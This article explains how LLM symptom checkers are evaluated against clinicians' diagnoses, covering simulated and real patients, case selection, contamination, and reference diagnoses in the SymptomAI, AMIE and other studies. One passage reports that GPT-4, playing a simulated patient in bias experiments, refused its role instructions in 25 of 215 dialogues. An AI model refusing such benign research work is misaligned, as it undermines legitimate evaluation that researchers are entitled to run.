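# Evaluating LLM Symptom Checkers Against Clinicians' Diagnoses in Multi-Turn Interviews

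## What an interviewing symptom checker does and how it is tested

A symptom checker is a website, app or chatbot that takes a description of someone's symptoms and returns conditions that might explain them, often with advice on where to seek care and how soon. Its users are mostly people without medical training. Older symptom checkers ask fixed questions with fixed answers. Newer ones use a large language model (LLM), a program trained on very large amounts of text to generate text, and interview the person in ordinary language. To measure how well such a system diagnoses, researchers run it on a set of cases and count how often its suggestions agree with clinicians' diagnoses. Every step involves choices, and some of them can change the measured agreement considerably even when the system stays the same.

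### From a complaint to a list

Doctors rarely know the cause of a new complaint at once, so they start with a differential diagnosis (or differential), a list of conditions that could explain the patient's symptoms, usually ordered from most to least likely.

Suppose a 45-year-old woman reports pain under her right ribs since last night. Gallstones, an ulcer, a strained muscle or pneumonia at the base of the right lung would explain it, and a careful doctor also considers a heart attack because missing one is so dangerous. If the pain began an hour after a heavy meal and spreads to the shoulder blade, gallstones become more likely. If it sharpens with every breath and she has a cough and a fever, pneumonia becomes more likely. A single answer usually doesn't settle the diagnosis, but it changes the ranking of possible causes a little, and the most useful question is the one whose possible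 answers would change that ranking most.

Doctors call this taking a history, and medical schools teach a standard set of questions for it: when the symptom started, where it is, what it feels like, how bad it is, what makes it better or worse, and what other symptoms came with it. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that the history alone provides the basis for 75–80% of diagnoses. That estimate is a large part of the case that a chatbot could diagnose patients, but it rests on research from between 1975 and 2000, long before people described their symptoms to chatbots. Breda and Sunshine (2026) acknowledge in *SymptomAI*, a Google blog post about the same project, that a chat may miss body language, the patient's appearance, the medical record and whatever a family doctor already knows about the person.

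An LLM symptom checker imitates a clinician taking a patient's history. The person types an opening complaint, the system asks follow-up questions, and after some number of turns (a turn is one message from the system and the reply to it) it presents a ranked list of possible diagnoses and advice about what to do next. The advice on where and how soon to seek care is called the disposition.

AMIE, a research system from Google whose name stands for Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer, shows how developers build this in practice. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, describe a version that used a general-purpose model with no extra medical training. Its behaviour as an interviewer came from written instructions, different for each of five phases:

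1. In the intake phase the system collects basic details and the main complaint.
2. During history taking it generates questions from its current hypotheses and from the gaps in what it knows, with no fixed script.
3. It then tests the leading hypotheses, tries to separate the ones that remain, and reads its understanding back to the patient for correction.
4. It presents possible diagnoses, worded tentatively, as things to discuss with a doctor.
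5. It answers the patient's remaining questions, and sometimes revises its assessment, until the patient ends the chat.

Throughout the interview, the software updates a file that the patient does not see. It contains a summary of the case, a working differential, a list of missing information and a draft care plan. Researchers can therefore score the differential at any turn, even when the system has not shown it to the patient.

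### From question trees to conversations

Symptom checkers that ask questions are older than LLMs. *Diagnostic Performance of an App-Based Symptom Checker in Mental Disorders* describes the usual design as a structured interview or a series of multiple-choice questions, followed by one or more suggested conditions in order of likelihood, sometimes with a note that, for example, "7 out of 10 persons with these symptoms" had the condition. *Evaluating the diagnostic and triage performance of digital and online symptom checkers* audited how eight of these tools handle heart attacks. One of them asked roughly 43 questions per case, each answered yes, no or don't know, and returned up to five diagnoses.

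The first systematic test of symptom checkers' accuracy was *Evaluation of symptom checkers for self diagnosis and triage* (Semigran, Linder and colleagues, 2015). It tested 23 free English-language checkers on 45 vignettes, which are short written descriptions of patients composed for teaching or testing. Fifteen described emergencies, fifteen described conditions that call for a doctor but aren't emergencies, and fifteen described problems that people can look after at home. According to *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers* (Kopka and Feufel, 2026), the vignettes came from medical textbooks and similar material, two physicians settled the most appropriate action for each, and a researcher from outside the project entered the cases into the checkers.

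The correct diagnosis was first on the list in 34% of evaluations (95% confidence interval 31–37%) and among the first 20 entries in 58% (55–62%), according to I.M. Matters (2015), a publication of the American College of Physicians. These figures are top-1 and top-20 accuracies; top-k accuracy is the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis appears among the first k entries.

The 34% is a percentage of 770 evaluations, each of one checker on one vignette, according to the systematic review *Digital and online symptom checkers and health assessment/triage services*. Of the 23 tools, Comstock, in *BMJ: Symptom checkers get diagnosis right 34 percent of the time*, counts eleven that gave both diagnoses and triage advice (advice on how urgently to seek care), eight that gave only diagnoses and four that gave only triage advice. Nineteen diagnosing tools and 45 vignettes would make 855 pairs,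 so some pairs must have been left out of the total. Performance varied widely between tools, and between common and rare conditions. The 34% is therefore an average over the free checkers of 2015 and a particular set of textbook cases, and it would be a poor guess at the accuracy of any one product.

The same review found eight studies with data on diagnostic accuracy, and nearly all of them judged it poor. In the one exception, 59 people at a student health centre used a checker and then saw a clinician. The study reported very good agreement among the main complaint, the checker's classification and the clinician's diagnosis (kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.89–0.94). Such agreement may well be easier to reach than naming the exact disease. The study also used real patients, while most of the others used vignettes. These differences make it impossible to tell how much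 of the better result is due to the software.

Kopka and Feufel note that most later studies copied Semigran's procedure, some with more vignettes or plainer wording, and that researchers eventually used it to test LLMs. The 2015 checkers had to ask for information, and a person looked up the answers in the vignette. Because an LLM can read the vignette itself, the early LLM tests gave it the complete text in one message and asked for a diagnosis, without an interview.

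*Importance of Patient History in Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Medical Diagnosis* reused Semigran's vignettes but selected those with physical examination findings, test data and a medical history. It excluded twelve cases because the patient had undergone no examination or laboratory test, and three more because the vignette had no single distinct diagnosis. That selection is reasonable for studying how much the history contributes to a diagnosis. A test of symptom checkers should keep the excluded cases, because people at home have no laboratory results and a symptom checker also has to handle cases without a clear answer.

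The writer of a complete vignette has also done much of the diagnostic work in advance by deciding which facts matter. Kopka and Feufel point out that clinicians mostly write vignettes with the diagnosis and test results already in front of them. A real user supplies the facts piece by piece, leaves out important ones, adds irrelevant ones, and may never mention the shoulder blade unless somebody asks. This is why accuracy can fall steeply when a layperson relays the case to the model.

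Interview tests require the symptom checker to ask questions, and researchers have used three kinds of respondent to answer them. The first is a simulated patient, a second language model that answers from a case description and is cheap to run for many interviews. The second is a patient actor, a person trained to play a patient from a script. Google's earlier AMIE studies used actors in a test modelled on medical students' practical exams. The third is a real patient with a real complaint. *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, 2026) presents AMIE's move into a clinic as the step from simulation to real patients.

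Diagnostic systems are still tested in simulation. In October 2026, IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) covered a peer-reviewed test of Microsoft's MAI-DxO, which works towards a diagnosis step by step in a controlled simulation. MAI-DxO also selects medical tests and considers their estimated cost. A symptom checker can only ask questions, so a score from one task does not carry over to the other.

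### Two studies with real patients

SymptomAI is a set of research chatbots that Google ran from June 2025 to April 2026 through Fitbit Labs, the experimental area of its Fitbit health app. Breda and colleagues enrolled 13,917 participants and randomly assigned each to one of five versions, all built on the model Gemini 2.0 Flash. Participants described their own symptoms. One version let the user lead the conversation, two worked from the standard history questions, and two chose their own questions. The researchers asked participants at the start and again two weeks later whether a healthcare provider had given them a diagnosis. Of the 1,228 who reported one, a panel of clinicians examined 517 cases.

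The AMIE clinic study ran from April to November 2025 at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Adults with an urgent care appointment for a single complaint chatted with AMIE up to five days beforehand, while a physician watched every conversation live. Clinic staff had already judged that these patients did not need emergency care. Brodeur and colleagues analysed the 98 patients who completed both the chat and the appointment. The system ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first 50 conversations and on the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash after that. A preprint came out in March 2026, and Schaekermann (2026) announced the peer-reviewed version in October in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*. Live Well News also reports 98 patients for that version in *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026).

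The two studies complement each other fairly well. The SymptomAI study had many participants and covered a broad range of everyday complaints, but it relied on what participants said their doctors had told them. The AMIE study was small and came from one practice, but its researchers could read the medical records. Google developed both systems and helped evaluate them, and the models are older than those in use in December 2026.

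### The chain from case to claim

An evaluation of this kind is a chain of seven steps, and a fault in any of them passes into everything after it.

1. The *case* is a patient, real or written, together with a reference diagnosis, the single diagnosis that the evaluation treats as correct. The cases may be tidier than the complaints people really bring, and the reference may be wrong or only one of several defensible answers, a weakness that *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps* acknowledges for vignettes in which a complaint appears for the first time.

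2. In the *interview* the system asks and somebody answers. A vignette rarely covers everything a checker might ask, so the person answering has to improvise, and Kopka and Feufel report that clinicians fall back on their clinical judgement where laypeople guess or ignore the question.

3. The *list* is the differential that the system produces at the end. An LLM can return different lists for identical input, so a single run may misstate its usual performance.

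4. The *match* is a decision on whether an entry on the list is the same condition as the reference diagnosis, and either a clinician or an auto-rater (a language model doing that job) makes it. If the reference is an inflamed gallbladder and the list has "gallstones", a strict rater and a lenient one will disagree, and the system's accuracy changes with the rater.

5. The *score* turns many such decisions into a number, commonly a top-k accuracy. A larger k can only raise it, so a system may look good on the strength of diagnoses that sit too far down the list for any user to take seriously.

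6. The *comparison* sets that number beside the performance of doctors on the same cases. It can be unfair in a way that is easy to overlook: the clinicians in SymptomAI, as Breda and Sunshine acknowledge, read finished transcripts and could not ask questions of their own.

7. The *claim* is what the evaluators, or the company's press office, conclude from all this. It goes wrong when a statement about lists becomes a statement about patients, since a system can name the right disease and still send someone to bed who belongs in an emergency department.

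## Choosing the cases and who answers the questions

An evaluator has to choose who answers the symptom checker's questions. This can be a language model, an actor, a member of the public who pretends to have the illness in a written scenario, or a person who is really ill. The evaluator also has to choose the illnesses, and that choice alone can change a system's accuracy by more than twenty points.

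### Four ways to supply a patient

Simulated patients take the least time. In *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models*, Johri, Jeong and colleagues (2025) describe CRAFT-MD, their method for testing medical LLMs in conversation. Their software completes 10,000 conversations in 48–72 hours, and experts then spend 15–16 hours on checks. The researchers estimate that with people playing the patients, the same conversations would take 500 hours, and experts would need about 650 more to assess them. Using simulated patients also lets the evaluator control nearly everything and run the same case again on a new version of the symptom checker. The weakness is that a simulated patient has the whole case description in front of it, writes fluently, and is never frightened or bored.

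Patient actors need training and pay, and each can do only one interview at a time. But a doctor and a symptom checker can both interview the same simulated patient, which makes actors useful for comparing the two. The evaluator chooses the illness and which facts the actor knows. However, actors have rehearsed their story, which most sick people have not, and two actors may play the same script differently, as Bhatt, Ayyagari and Mishra (2024) point out in *A Scalable Approach to Benchmarking the In-Conversation Differential Diagnostic Accuracy*.

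Recruiting members of the public to answer the questions costs surprisingly little. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 people online and paid them £2.25 each, or roughly £3,000 altogether. The evaluator knows the right answer because they commissioned the scenario, and they can see how ordinary people phrase things and what they leave out. But the participants don't have the illness, so someone reading about a headache can't check whether it gets worse when they bend over, and has little reason to care whether the advice is right.

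Real patients describe their own complaints in their own words, and they leave things out. The evaluator can't choose the disease or how far it has progressed, and can't ensure that anyone ever identifies it. A patient also can't give the same first interview twice. The main expense is clinicians' time. SymptomAI's participants were unpaid, but Breda and colleagues needed more than 250 hours of clinicians' work to annotate the conversations, and in the AMIE clinic study a physician had to watch every chat live.

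Kopka and Feufel recommend running the cheapest tests first. An evaluator would start with vignettes, run a study with users if the results are good, and run a clinical trial only on the tools that do well in both. This saves a lot of money if the cheap tests predict the results of the expensive ones, but the best evidence so far, from Bean and colleagues, suggests that they may be poor predictors.

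### How a simulated interview runs

Three designs illustrate the method. One is CRAFT-MD. Another is AgentClinic, a simulated clinic that Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues (2026) describe in *AgentClinic*. The last is SymptomCheck Bench, from the company MedAsk, which makes a symptom checker of its own. The fullest instructions for a simulated patient come from a fourth test, which Bhatt and colleagues ran on August, their company's health chatbot. A run goes roughly like this:

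1. **Case file.** The evaluator takes a case with a known diagnosis and divides up the facts, so that each model sees only its own share. For AgentClinic, GPT-4 sorted exam questions into structured files, and people then checked each one. The template in the 2024 preprint of *AgentClinic* gives the patient an age and sex, a history, one main symptom, a list of secondary symptoms, past illnesses and social circumstances. Vital signs and examination findings sit in a separate part of the file. The diagnosis goes only to the grader.

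2. **Patient model.** A language model receives the patient's share and some instructions. CRAFT-MD's instruction is short: answer in lay language, on the basis of the vignette. Bhatt and colleagues wrote stricter rules. Their patient starts with the most distressing symptom, answers only what it is asked, volunteers nothing and sticks to the vignette. If the patient in the vignette is under 18 or over 80, the model speaks as somebody else on their behalf.

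3. **Doctor model.** This is the system under test. In CRAFT-MD it asks about symptoms, medical history, medications and family history until it is confident of a diagnosis. In AgentClinic it can also request examinations and scans from a "measurement agent", a model that holds the results. A symptom checker in somebody's kitchen has no such helper, so an evaluator who borrows AgentClinic to test one should switch the measurement agent off.

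4. **Turn limit.** AgentClinic's doctor gets 20 exchanges, with the patient and the measurement agent together, and must then commit itself. The limit affects the score, so it belongs in the write-up.

5. **Grader.** Another model compares the final diagnosis with the reference diagnosis. CRAFT-MD's grader answers yes or no to whether two disease names are equivalent, and it makes mistakes of its own.

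6. **Human check.** In CRAFT-MD, medical experts read some of the conversations. They look for a history with gaps in it, for a patient who invents facts or talks like a textbook, and for bad grading.

The second step needs a rule for questions that the case file doesn't answer. Kopka and Feufel tell people who type vignettes into symptom checkers to choose "not sure" in these cases and add nothing. The same rule would work equally well for a language model answering the questions. They also want at least two people to enter every case, with the result decided by majority vote. The equivalent in simulation is to run each case several times.

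SymptomCheck Bench is a test of the same kind. In *Show HN*, a July 2025 post on the forum Hacker News, klemenvod, a member of MedAsk's team, describes the company's diagnostic test as "OSCE-style". An OSCE is the practical exam in which medical students interview actors. klemenvod adds that MedAsk builds its benchmarks to evaluate its own model and has published them.

MedAsk deserves credit for publishing a benchmark that anyone can rerun, but it also sells the product being tested and can keep adjusting that product until it does well. Tests built this way tend to favor the company's own product, as MedAsk's separate triage benchmark did. *Open-sourcing our clinical triage benchmark for evaluating LLMs* reports 87.6% accuracy for MedAsk's model, 75.6% for OpenAI's o3 and 68.9% for GPT-4.5 on 45 vignettes. August has the same problem, since Bhatt and colleagues, who report that it named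 the right diagnosis first in 327 of 400 cases (81.8%), work for the company that makes it. These numbers may well be right, but before relying on them, a buyer should repeat the test with another patient model and with cases that the product's maker has never seen.

### From vignette to conversation

Johri and colleagues ran 2,000 cases through CRAFT-MD in several formats. The model either read the complete vignette or interviewed the simulated patient, and it either chose from four possible diagnoses or named one without a list of options. The table gives the percentage of correct diagnoses.

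| Model | Vignette, four options | Conversation, four options | Vignette, no options | Conversation, no options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82.0 | 62.7 | 48.6 | 26.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 65.7 | 46.7 | 37.5 | 16.9 |
| Mistral-v2-7b | 63.7 | 42.6 | 22.2 | 6.6 |
| LLaMA-2-7b | 39.5 | 31.9 | 16.9 | 6.6 |

Nobody offers a symptom checker four options, so the two columns on the right are the relevant ones. GPT-4 lost almost half its accuracy there when it had to ask for the facts. (It still did better than when it heard only the opening complaint, which gave 13.3%.)

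The loss may have occurred because important facts never came out, or because the model failed to combine facts scattered over a long chat. To separate these explanations, Johri and colleagues had each conversation rewritten as a single paragraph containing only what the patient had revealed. With four options, the rewriting raised GPT-4's accuracy from 62.7% to 66.9%, recovering about a fifth of the loss. Without options, it made no significant difference. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from facts that never came out.

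Poor interviewing explains only part of the drop. Most of the cases were questions from the US medical licensing exam, which often include laboratory results and examination findings that a patient at home could not supply. Some of the drop comes from losing that information. To measure interviewing alone, an evaluator should remove those findings from the vignettes before making the comparison.

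*Evaluating Large Language Model Diagnostic Performance on JAMA Clinical Challenges* deals with this differently. It converts 815 diagnostic cases from a series of difficult cases in the medical journal JAMA into conversations. One model plays the patient and has the history, while a second provides examination findings, laboratory results and scans on request, so the doctor model could in principle obtain everything in the vignette. Even with multiple-choice answers, accuracy was lower in conversation than with the full vignette. It fell from 79.8% to 69.1% for OpenAI's o1, from 74.5% to 51.3% for GPT-4o, from 70.9% to 49.7% for LLaMA-3-70B, and from 69.0% to 34.0% for a version of the same Llama model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. In conversations without answer choices, o1 reached 31.7% and the others between 9.3% and 22.9%.

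None of these models is recent, and the strongest had the smallest drop, so current systems may lose less, but this would need a new measurement. A vignette score can't replace that measurement, because drops ranged from 11 to 35 points among models whose vignette scores were within 11 points of each other.

The model that plays the patient can also affect the result. Schmidgall and colleagues kept GPT-4 as the doctor in AgentClinic and changed only the patient model. GPT-4 diagnosed 52% of cases when GPT-4 was also the patient, 48% with GPT-3.5 and 46% with Mixtral. They think GPT-4 makes a better patient because its answers contain more detail. The margin of error on GPT-4's score was 3.3 points either way, so some of the difference could be chance. If the difference is real, a patient that gives more detail can raise a system's accuracy by several points even when the system's questions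 are no better. An evaluator should report which model and version played the patient, keep it fixed when comparing systems, and repeat at least part of the test with a different one.

Getting a language model to play a difficult patient is also hard. Schmidgall and colleagues told some simulated patients to distrust the doctor or fixate on one ailment, which lowered GPT-4's accuracy by at most 4 points. But in the runs on gender bias, GPT-4 openly refused to follow its instructions in 25 of 215 dialogues. The small drop may therefore reflect GPT-4's failure to play these patients as instructed more than how well a symptom checker would handle a suspicious user.

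### What happened with 1,298 members of the public

Bean and colleagues ran the most informative test of whether any of this applies to people. They collected data between August and October 2024, and *Nature Medicine* published the trial in February 2026.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a 20-year-old student who gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. They revised each one until they agreed on the best disposition, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors then read the scenarios and listed the conditions that could explain them. For each scenario, the researchers combined these lists into a reference differential, the set of conditions that clinicians judged reasonable. For the headache, it included meningitis, cluster headache and subarachnoid haemorrhage, which is bleeding around the brain.

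The 1,298 participants, all UK adults, were randomly assigned to one of four groups. Three groups each chatted with a different LLM (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they normally used at home, which for most people meant an internet search or what they already knew. Each participant worked through one or two scenarios, giving 600 responses per group. At the end, participants chose a disposition and listed the conditions they had considered.

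The researchers scored the participant's own final answer rather than a list from the model. They counted it as correct if at least one of the conditions the participant wrote down was in the reference differential.

When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. Participants who used the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the LLM users (95% confidence interval 1.45–2.13). The models alone chose the right disposition in 56.3% of cases. Their users did so in fewer than 44.2%, with no significant difference from the control group.

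The other sixty points were lost at two stages. The researchers searched the chats for every condition the models had mentioned. GPT-4o had named a relevant one in 65.7% of conversations, Llama 3 in 67.0% and Command R+ in 73.2%. These rates are well below 94.9%, so part of the loss happened before the model had the facts it needed. The rest happened when the model named a relevant condition but the participant then reported none. Subtracting the participants' maximum of 34.5% from the models' rates shows that this happened in at least 31% of conversations with GPT-4o, 32% with Llama 3 and 38% with Command R+.

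The transcripts help explain both losses. Bean and colleagues read 30 of them closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the user's opening message contained only part of the necessary information, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only 7 of those. Two people described a subarachnoid haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room while the other was correctly told to seek emergency care. Information was also lost from model to user. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34.0% were relevant. Participants were hardly better than chance at choosing among them, as 38.7% of the conditions they finally listed were relevant.

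The trial's 34.5% figure describes what people wrote down after talking to the AI, but the SymptomAI paper by Breda and colleagues cites it as evidence that top-3 accuracy falls from 94.9% to 34.5% when a layperson relays the case to the AI. The model named a relevant condition in 66–73% of conversations, which is a closer comparison with a symptom checker's list. Even that figure is generous, because it counts a mention of any condition in the reference differential, anywhere in the chat.

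The trial is also a limited guide to symptom checkers, because the participants weren't ill and the three models were general chatbots that let the user lead. A symptom checker leads the interview itself, which should recover some of the facts that users left out but would do less about the second loss. A ranked list with the most likely cause at the top may be easier to use than a few names scattered through a chat, but only a test that scores the user's answer can show whether it is.

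Bean and colleagues then replaced the participants with a language model, which received the scenario and the same two questions, consulted one of the three LLMs and gave its answers. They ran this ten times for each pairing of scenario and LLM. The simulated participants named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the real ones. Their results were also strangely uniform, since in 26 of the 30 pairings all ten got the disposition right or all ten got it wrong.

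A simulation that overestimates people's accuracy could still be useful if it showed which scenarios they find difficult, but this one did not. The researchers fitted a line relating the real participants' accuracy on each scenario to the simulated participants' accuracy. A slope of 1 would mean that a scenario 10 points easier in simulation was also 10 points easier for people. For relevant conditions, the slopes were −0.01 with GPT-4o, −0.17 with Llama 3 and −0.01 with Command R+, so there was no sign of a relationship. For disposition, they were between 0.20 and 0.33. With only ten scenarios per model, the margins of error are wide, up to 0.5, so the results are compatible with a weak relationship but not with a slope of 1.

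This is strong evidence against using a simulated patient to forecast how well the public will do. It is weaker evidence on whether simulation can rank two symptom checkers correctly, because the study compared scenarios, not systems. The study also tested only one fairly simple simulation. Stricter rules, like those Bhatt and colleagues wrote for August, might produce more lifelike patients, but somebody would have to check those patients against real users, as this study did.

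### Which complaints go into the test

Evaluators also choose the case mix, meaning which conditions are in the test and in what proportions. Breda and colleagues compared Gemini's accuracy on four kinds of material, and the ranking is unexpected.

| Cases | Number | Average length in words | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) | 301 | 1,043 | 81.6% |
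| Short vignettes written for testing symptom checkers | 50 | 78 | 91.5% |
| Survey of people with a recent illness | 1,509 | 422 | 77.7% |
| SymptomAI's own conversations | 1,228 | 748 | 72.6% |

(At one point in the paper's text the last two percentages are swapped. The detailed breakdown by type of illness agrees with the order given here.)

The model did better on NEJM case reports than on the everyday complaints of Fitbit users, even though the NEJM publishes cases because they are unusual and hard to diagnose. Length doesn't explain the difference, since the SymptomAI conversations were nearly ten times as long as the short vignettes and gave the lowest accuracy of all. Breda and colleagues attribute it to ambiguity in what laypeople say, which is plausible.

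The rows also differ in other ways. The reference diagnosis in a published case has usually had far more scrutiny than one that a participant remembers and types into an app, and the model may have read the published cases during training. The nine-point gap between NEJM reports and real conversations therefore doesn't isolate the effect of any one difference, but it does show how poorly a score on published cases predicts a score on ordinary ones.

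Even among ordinary complaints, the mix of conditions affects the measured accuracy. SymptomAI's top-5 accuracy was about 61% for digestive conditions and 60% for endocrine, metabolic and kidney conditions, but about 90% for mental health and 86% for urological and reproductive conditions. The system would have scored about 60% on a test of only the first two groups and about 88% on a test of only the last two. An evaluator can't correct for this by assuming that some kinds of illness are always easier, because in the survey accuracy was 77% for mental health and 81% for endocrine, metabolic and kidney conditions, although the latter group had only 27 people.

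The source of the cases affected diagnostic accuracy in AgentClinic. Schmidgall and colleagues built one set of cases from licensing exam questions and another from hospital records, then ran eleven models on both. Nine did worse on the hospital cases. GPT-4 scored 51.6% on the exam cases and 34.0% on the hospital cases, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 62.1% and 42.9%.

#### Cases the model may have seen

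A language model's training text includes a large part of the public internet. If that text included a test case and its answer, the model may recall the diagnosis instead of working it out. Researchers call this contamination, and it is a risk for any published case, including exam questions, journal cases, and the 2015 Semigran vignettes, which MedAsk still used for its triage benchmark a decade later. Bhatt and colleagues describe contamination as a weakness of other tests, but their own 400 vignettes also come from an existing set.

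Johri and colleagues checked for contamination with MELD, a tool that tests whether a model can reproduce a text almost word for word. They found no sign that GPT-4 had been trained on their 2,000 cases. As they note, MELD has high precision but unknown recall, so the cases it flags are probably contaminated, but nobody knows how many contaminated cases it misses. A model could also learn from a vignette that an unusual combination of symptoms goes with a particular disease without being able to reproduce the text.

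New cases are the better protection. Johri and colleagues used 100 skin cases that they had written and kept private, alongside 100 from a public question bank. The real conversations in the SymptomAI study were also safe at first, because the model was already finished when the study began. But Breda and colleagues are releasing the conversations to qualified researchers, so an evaluator who uses them on a later model will have to check whether they were in its training data.

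#### Complaints that never reach the test

People who write vignettes leave out some cases because they don't think of them, and include others that don't belong. Kopka and Feufel give recurrent mouth ulcers as an example of a case that doesn't belong. The ulcers may puzzle someone the first time, but a person who has had them before recognises them and has no reason to open a symptom checker. Textbook vignettes also tend to describe typical cases, so they do little to test how a symptom checker handles unusual presentations.

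Studies with real patients lose cases in less visible ways. Around 40,000 Fitbit users signed up for SymptomAI, but only about a third completed a conversation, and fewer than a tenth of those were included in the accuracy figures. To be included, a participant had to write at least ten words in total and report a usable diagnosis from a healthcare provider. A Gemini model also removed conversations that it classified as impossible to assess. These exclusions make sense if the aim is to score diagnoses, but they also mean that the accuracy figures omit some of the interviews that failed completely because the user gave the system almost no information.

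Requiring a diagnosis excludes many more people. Someone whose cough clears up in a week usually never sees a doctor, so this requirement removes the mildest complaints, which are probably a large share of what people bring to a symptom checker. Breda and colleagues found that age, sex and type of illness hardly predicted who reported a diagnosis, which is somewhat reassuring, but they did not compare how severe the complaints were. At the severe end, the AMIE clinic study left out patients who needed emergency care.

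Cortico, a clinical software company, measured the effect of such selection by auditing the cases it had excluded from its benchmark, *MedSafe-Dx v0.3*, which covers recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The models' answers were unsafe on 27.0% of the excluded cases, compared with 14.8% of those it kept. AI models wrote the reference answers, and some of those models are in the ranking, so the exact percentages call for some caution. But Cortico itself concludes that its benchmark understates failures on complex patients.

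Kopka and Feufel suggest basing vignettes on real complaints, sampled in proportion to how often people enter each kind of symptom into symptom checkers. They recommend at least 45 cases, but admit that this number reflects what one person can manage, not evidence about the right size. They would then test the cases on a few symptom checkers and drop any case that the generally better tools get wrong and the worse ones get right, because it doesn't measure the same ability as the rest.

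They would also allow evaluators to drop cases that no tool solves, unless the case is clinically plausible and doctors can solve it. Evaluators need to apply that exception strictly, because a prospective user would most want to know about complaints that every symptom checker gets wrong and an ordinary doctor gets right.

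## Establishing the reference diagnosis

After choosing the cases, an evaluator has to find out what was wrong with each patient. Every source of a reference diagnosis is sometimes wrong. Many of these errors lower a system's score, because a system that names the real illness gets no credit. Others raise the score, because the system made the same mistake as the clinician or helped cause the clinician's mistake.

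### Where the answer can come from

| Source | What it rests on | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Vignette author | The author picks a disease and writes symptoms to fit it | Other diseases may fit the written facts equally well |
| Panel's agreed differential | Several clinicians judge the same facts | The panel may share a blind spot, and nobody learns what the patient had |
| Treating clinician | A conversation, an examination and the medical record | The diagnosis may come too early, and often nobody checks it |
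| Chart review after follow-up | Whatever the clinic recorded over the following weeks | Patients who recover or go elsewhere leave no new evidence |
| Confirming test | A laboratory result, a scan or similar | Tests give some false results, and doctors order them only for some patients |
| Patient's own report | What the patient remembers and types | The patient may misunderstand, shorten or misremember the diagnosis |

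Because a vignette's patient is invented, the author's diagnosis can't be wrong in the ordinary sense, but the vignette may not contain enough information to reach it. Suppose a textbook case of anaemia includes a blood count, and an evaluator deletes it because nobody has a blood count at home. The case now describes only a tired, pale woman who gets short of breath on the stairs. Heart failure could also explain her symptoms, but anaemia is still the only accepted answer. After any such edit, a clinician who hasn't seen the answer should diagnose the case again to check that the answer is still the best one.

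A confirming test is the strongest evidence for the patients who have one, but scoring only those patients would leave out much of what people bring to a symptom checker. Epidemiologists call this verification bias. Doctors order tests when they are unsure or worried. They usually diagnose colds and strained backs without any, and no laboratory test confirms migraine or depression.

The treating clinician has examined the patient, unlike someone reading a transcript, but is still often wrong. Breda and colleagues cite an estimate that 10–15% of clinical encounters result in a diagnostic error. A diagnosis reported by the patient includes those errors, plus the patient's own mistakes in reporting it. Chart review can correct some of these errors, but only if later events showed that the first diagnosis was wrong.

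### Chart review in the AMIE clinic study

In the AMIE clinic study, three internists who had not seen AMIE's output reviewed each patient's record eight weeks after the visit. They used later laboratory results, scans and specialists' notes to settle on the most reasonable final diagnosis. Two of the three then used the Bond/Graber scale to rate how close AMIE's list of possible diagnoses came to that final diagnosis.

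This procedure is careful and far better than taking the first diagnosis in the chart, but the blinding may have had a gap. One of the three internists also checked the anonymised chat transcripts, which contained AMIE's suggestions, for leftover personal details before they went to Google. Brodeur and colleagues do not give the order of the two tasks, so this internist may have seen AMIE's suggestions before helping to establish the reference diagnosis.

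Charts also contain mistakes. During the chat, two people turned out to want help with something other than the complaint in their record. The researchers excluded them because one concern involved pregnancy and the other mental health, which the study did not cover.

Eight weeks is long enough for most laboratory results and many referrals, but it doesn't help when the patient simply gets better, as many urgent care patients do. In those cases the final diagnosis was whatever the treating clinician had presumed, which Brodeur and colleagues call "a less robust reference standard".

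To see how much this mattered, one internist labelled how each of the 98 diagnoses had been established. A test had confirmed 46 of them, leaving 52 without a confirming test. A specialist had been involved in 31, and 35 rested on the treating clinician's presumption alone. The totals imply that 14 patients had both a confirming test and a specialist, while 17 saw a specialist but had no confirming test.

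AMIE's list contained the final diagnosis in 88 of the 98 cases (90%). Brodeur and colleagues plot the subgroup accuracies without printing the percentages. They report no significant differences, but say accuracy tended to be higher for the 52 patients without a confirming test.

AMIE missed ten diagnoses in total, which allows a rough estimate of its accuracy in each group. For the 46 patients with a test, its accuracy was at least 78% (36 of 46), even if all ten misses were in that group. If the reported trend holds for the whole list, at least five of the misses were among them, so its accuracy there was at most 89%. By the same reasoning, its accuracy for the patients without a test was between 90% and 100%.

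With groups this small, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the subgroups were similar in accuracy. Suppose seven of the ten misses were among the tested patients. Accuracy would then be 85% with a test and 94% without one. Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples, would give a p-value of about 0.18, well above the usual threshold of 0.05, so a nine-point gap could easily have gone undetected.

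The trend could have arisen without any bias in the reference diagnoses. As Brodeur and colleagues point out, if a patient needs a series of investigations, the final diagnosis depends on information that AMIE never had. Conditions that a doctor can diagnose without tests are probably also easier for a chatbot. But we would also expect the trend if AMIE's list had influenced the diagnoses made without tests.

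### When the system influences its own reference

Incorporation bias occurs when the evidence for the reference diagnosis includes the output of the system under test, so the system's score partly measures agreement with its own output.

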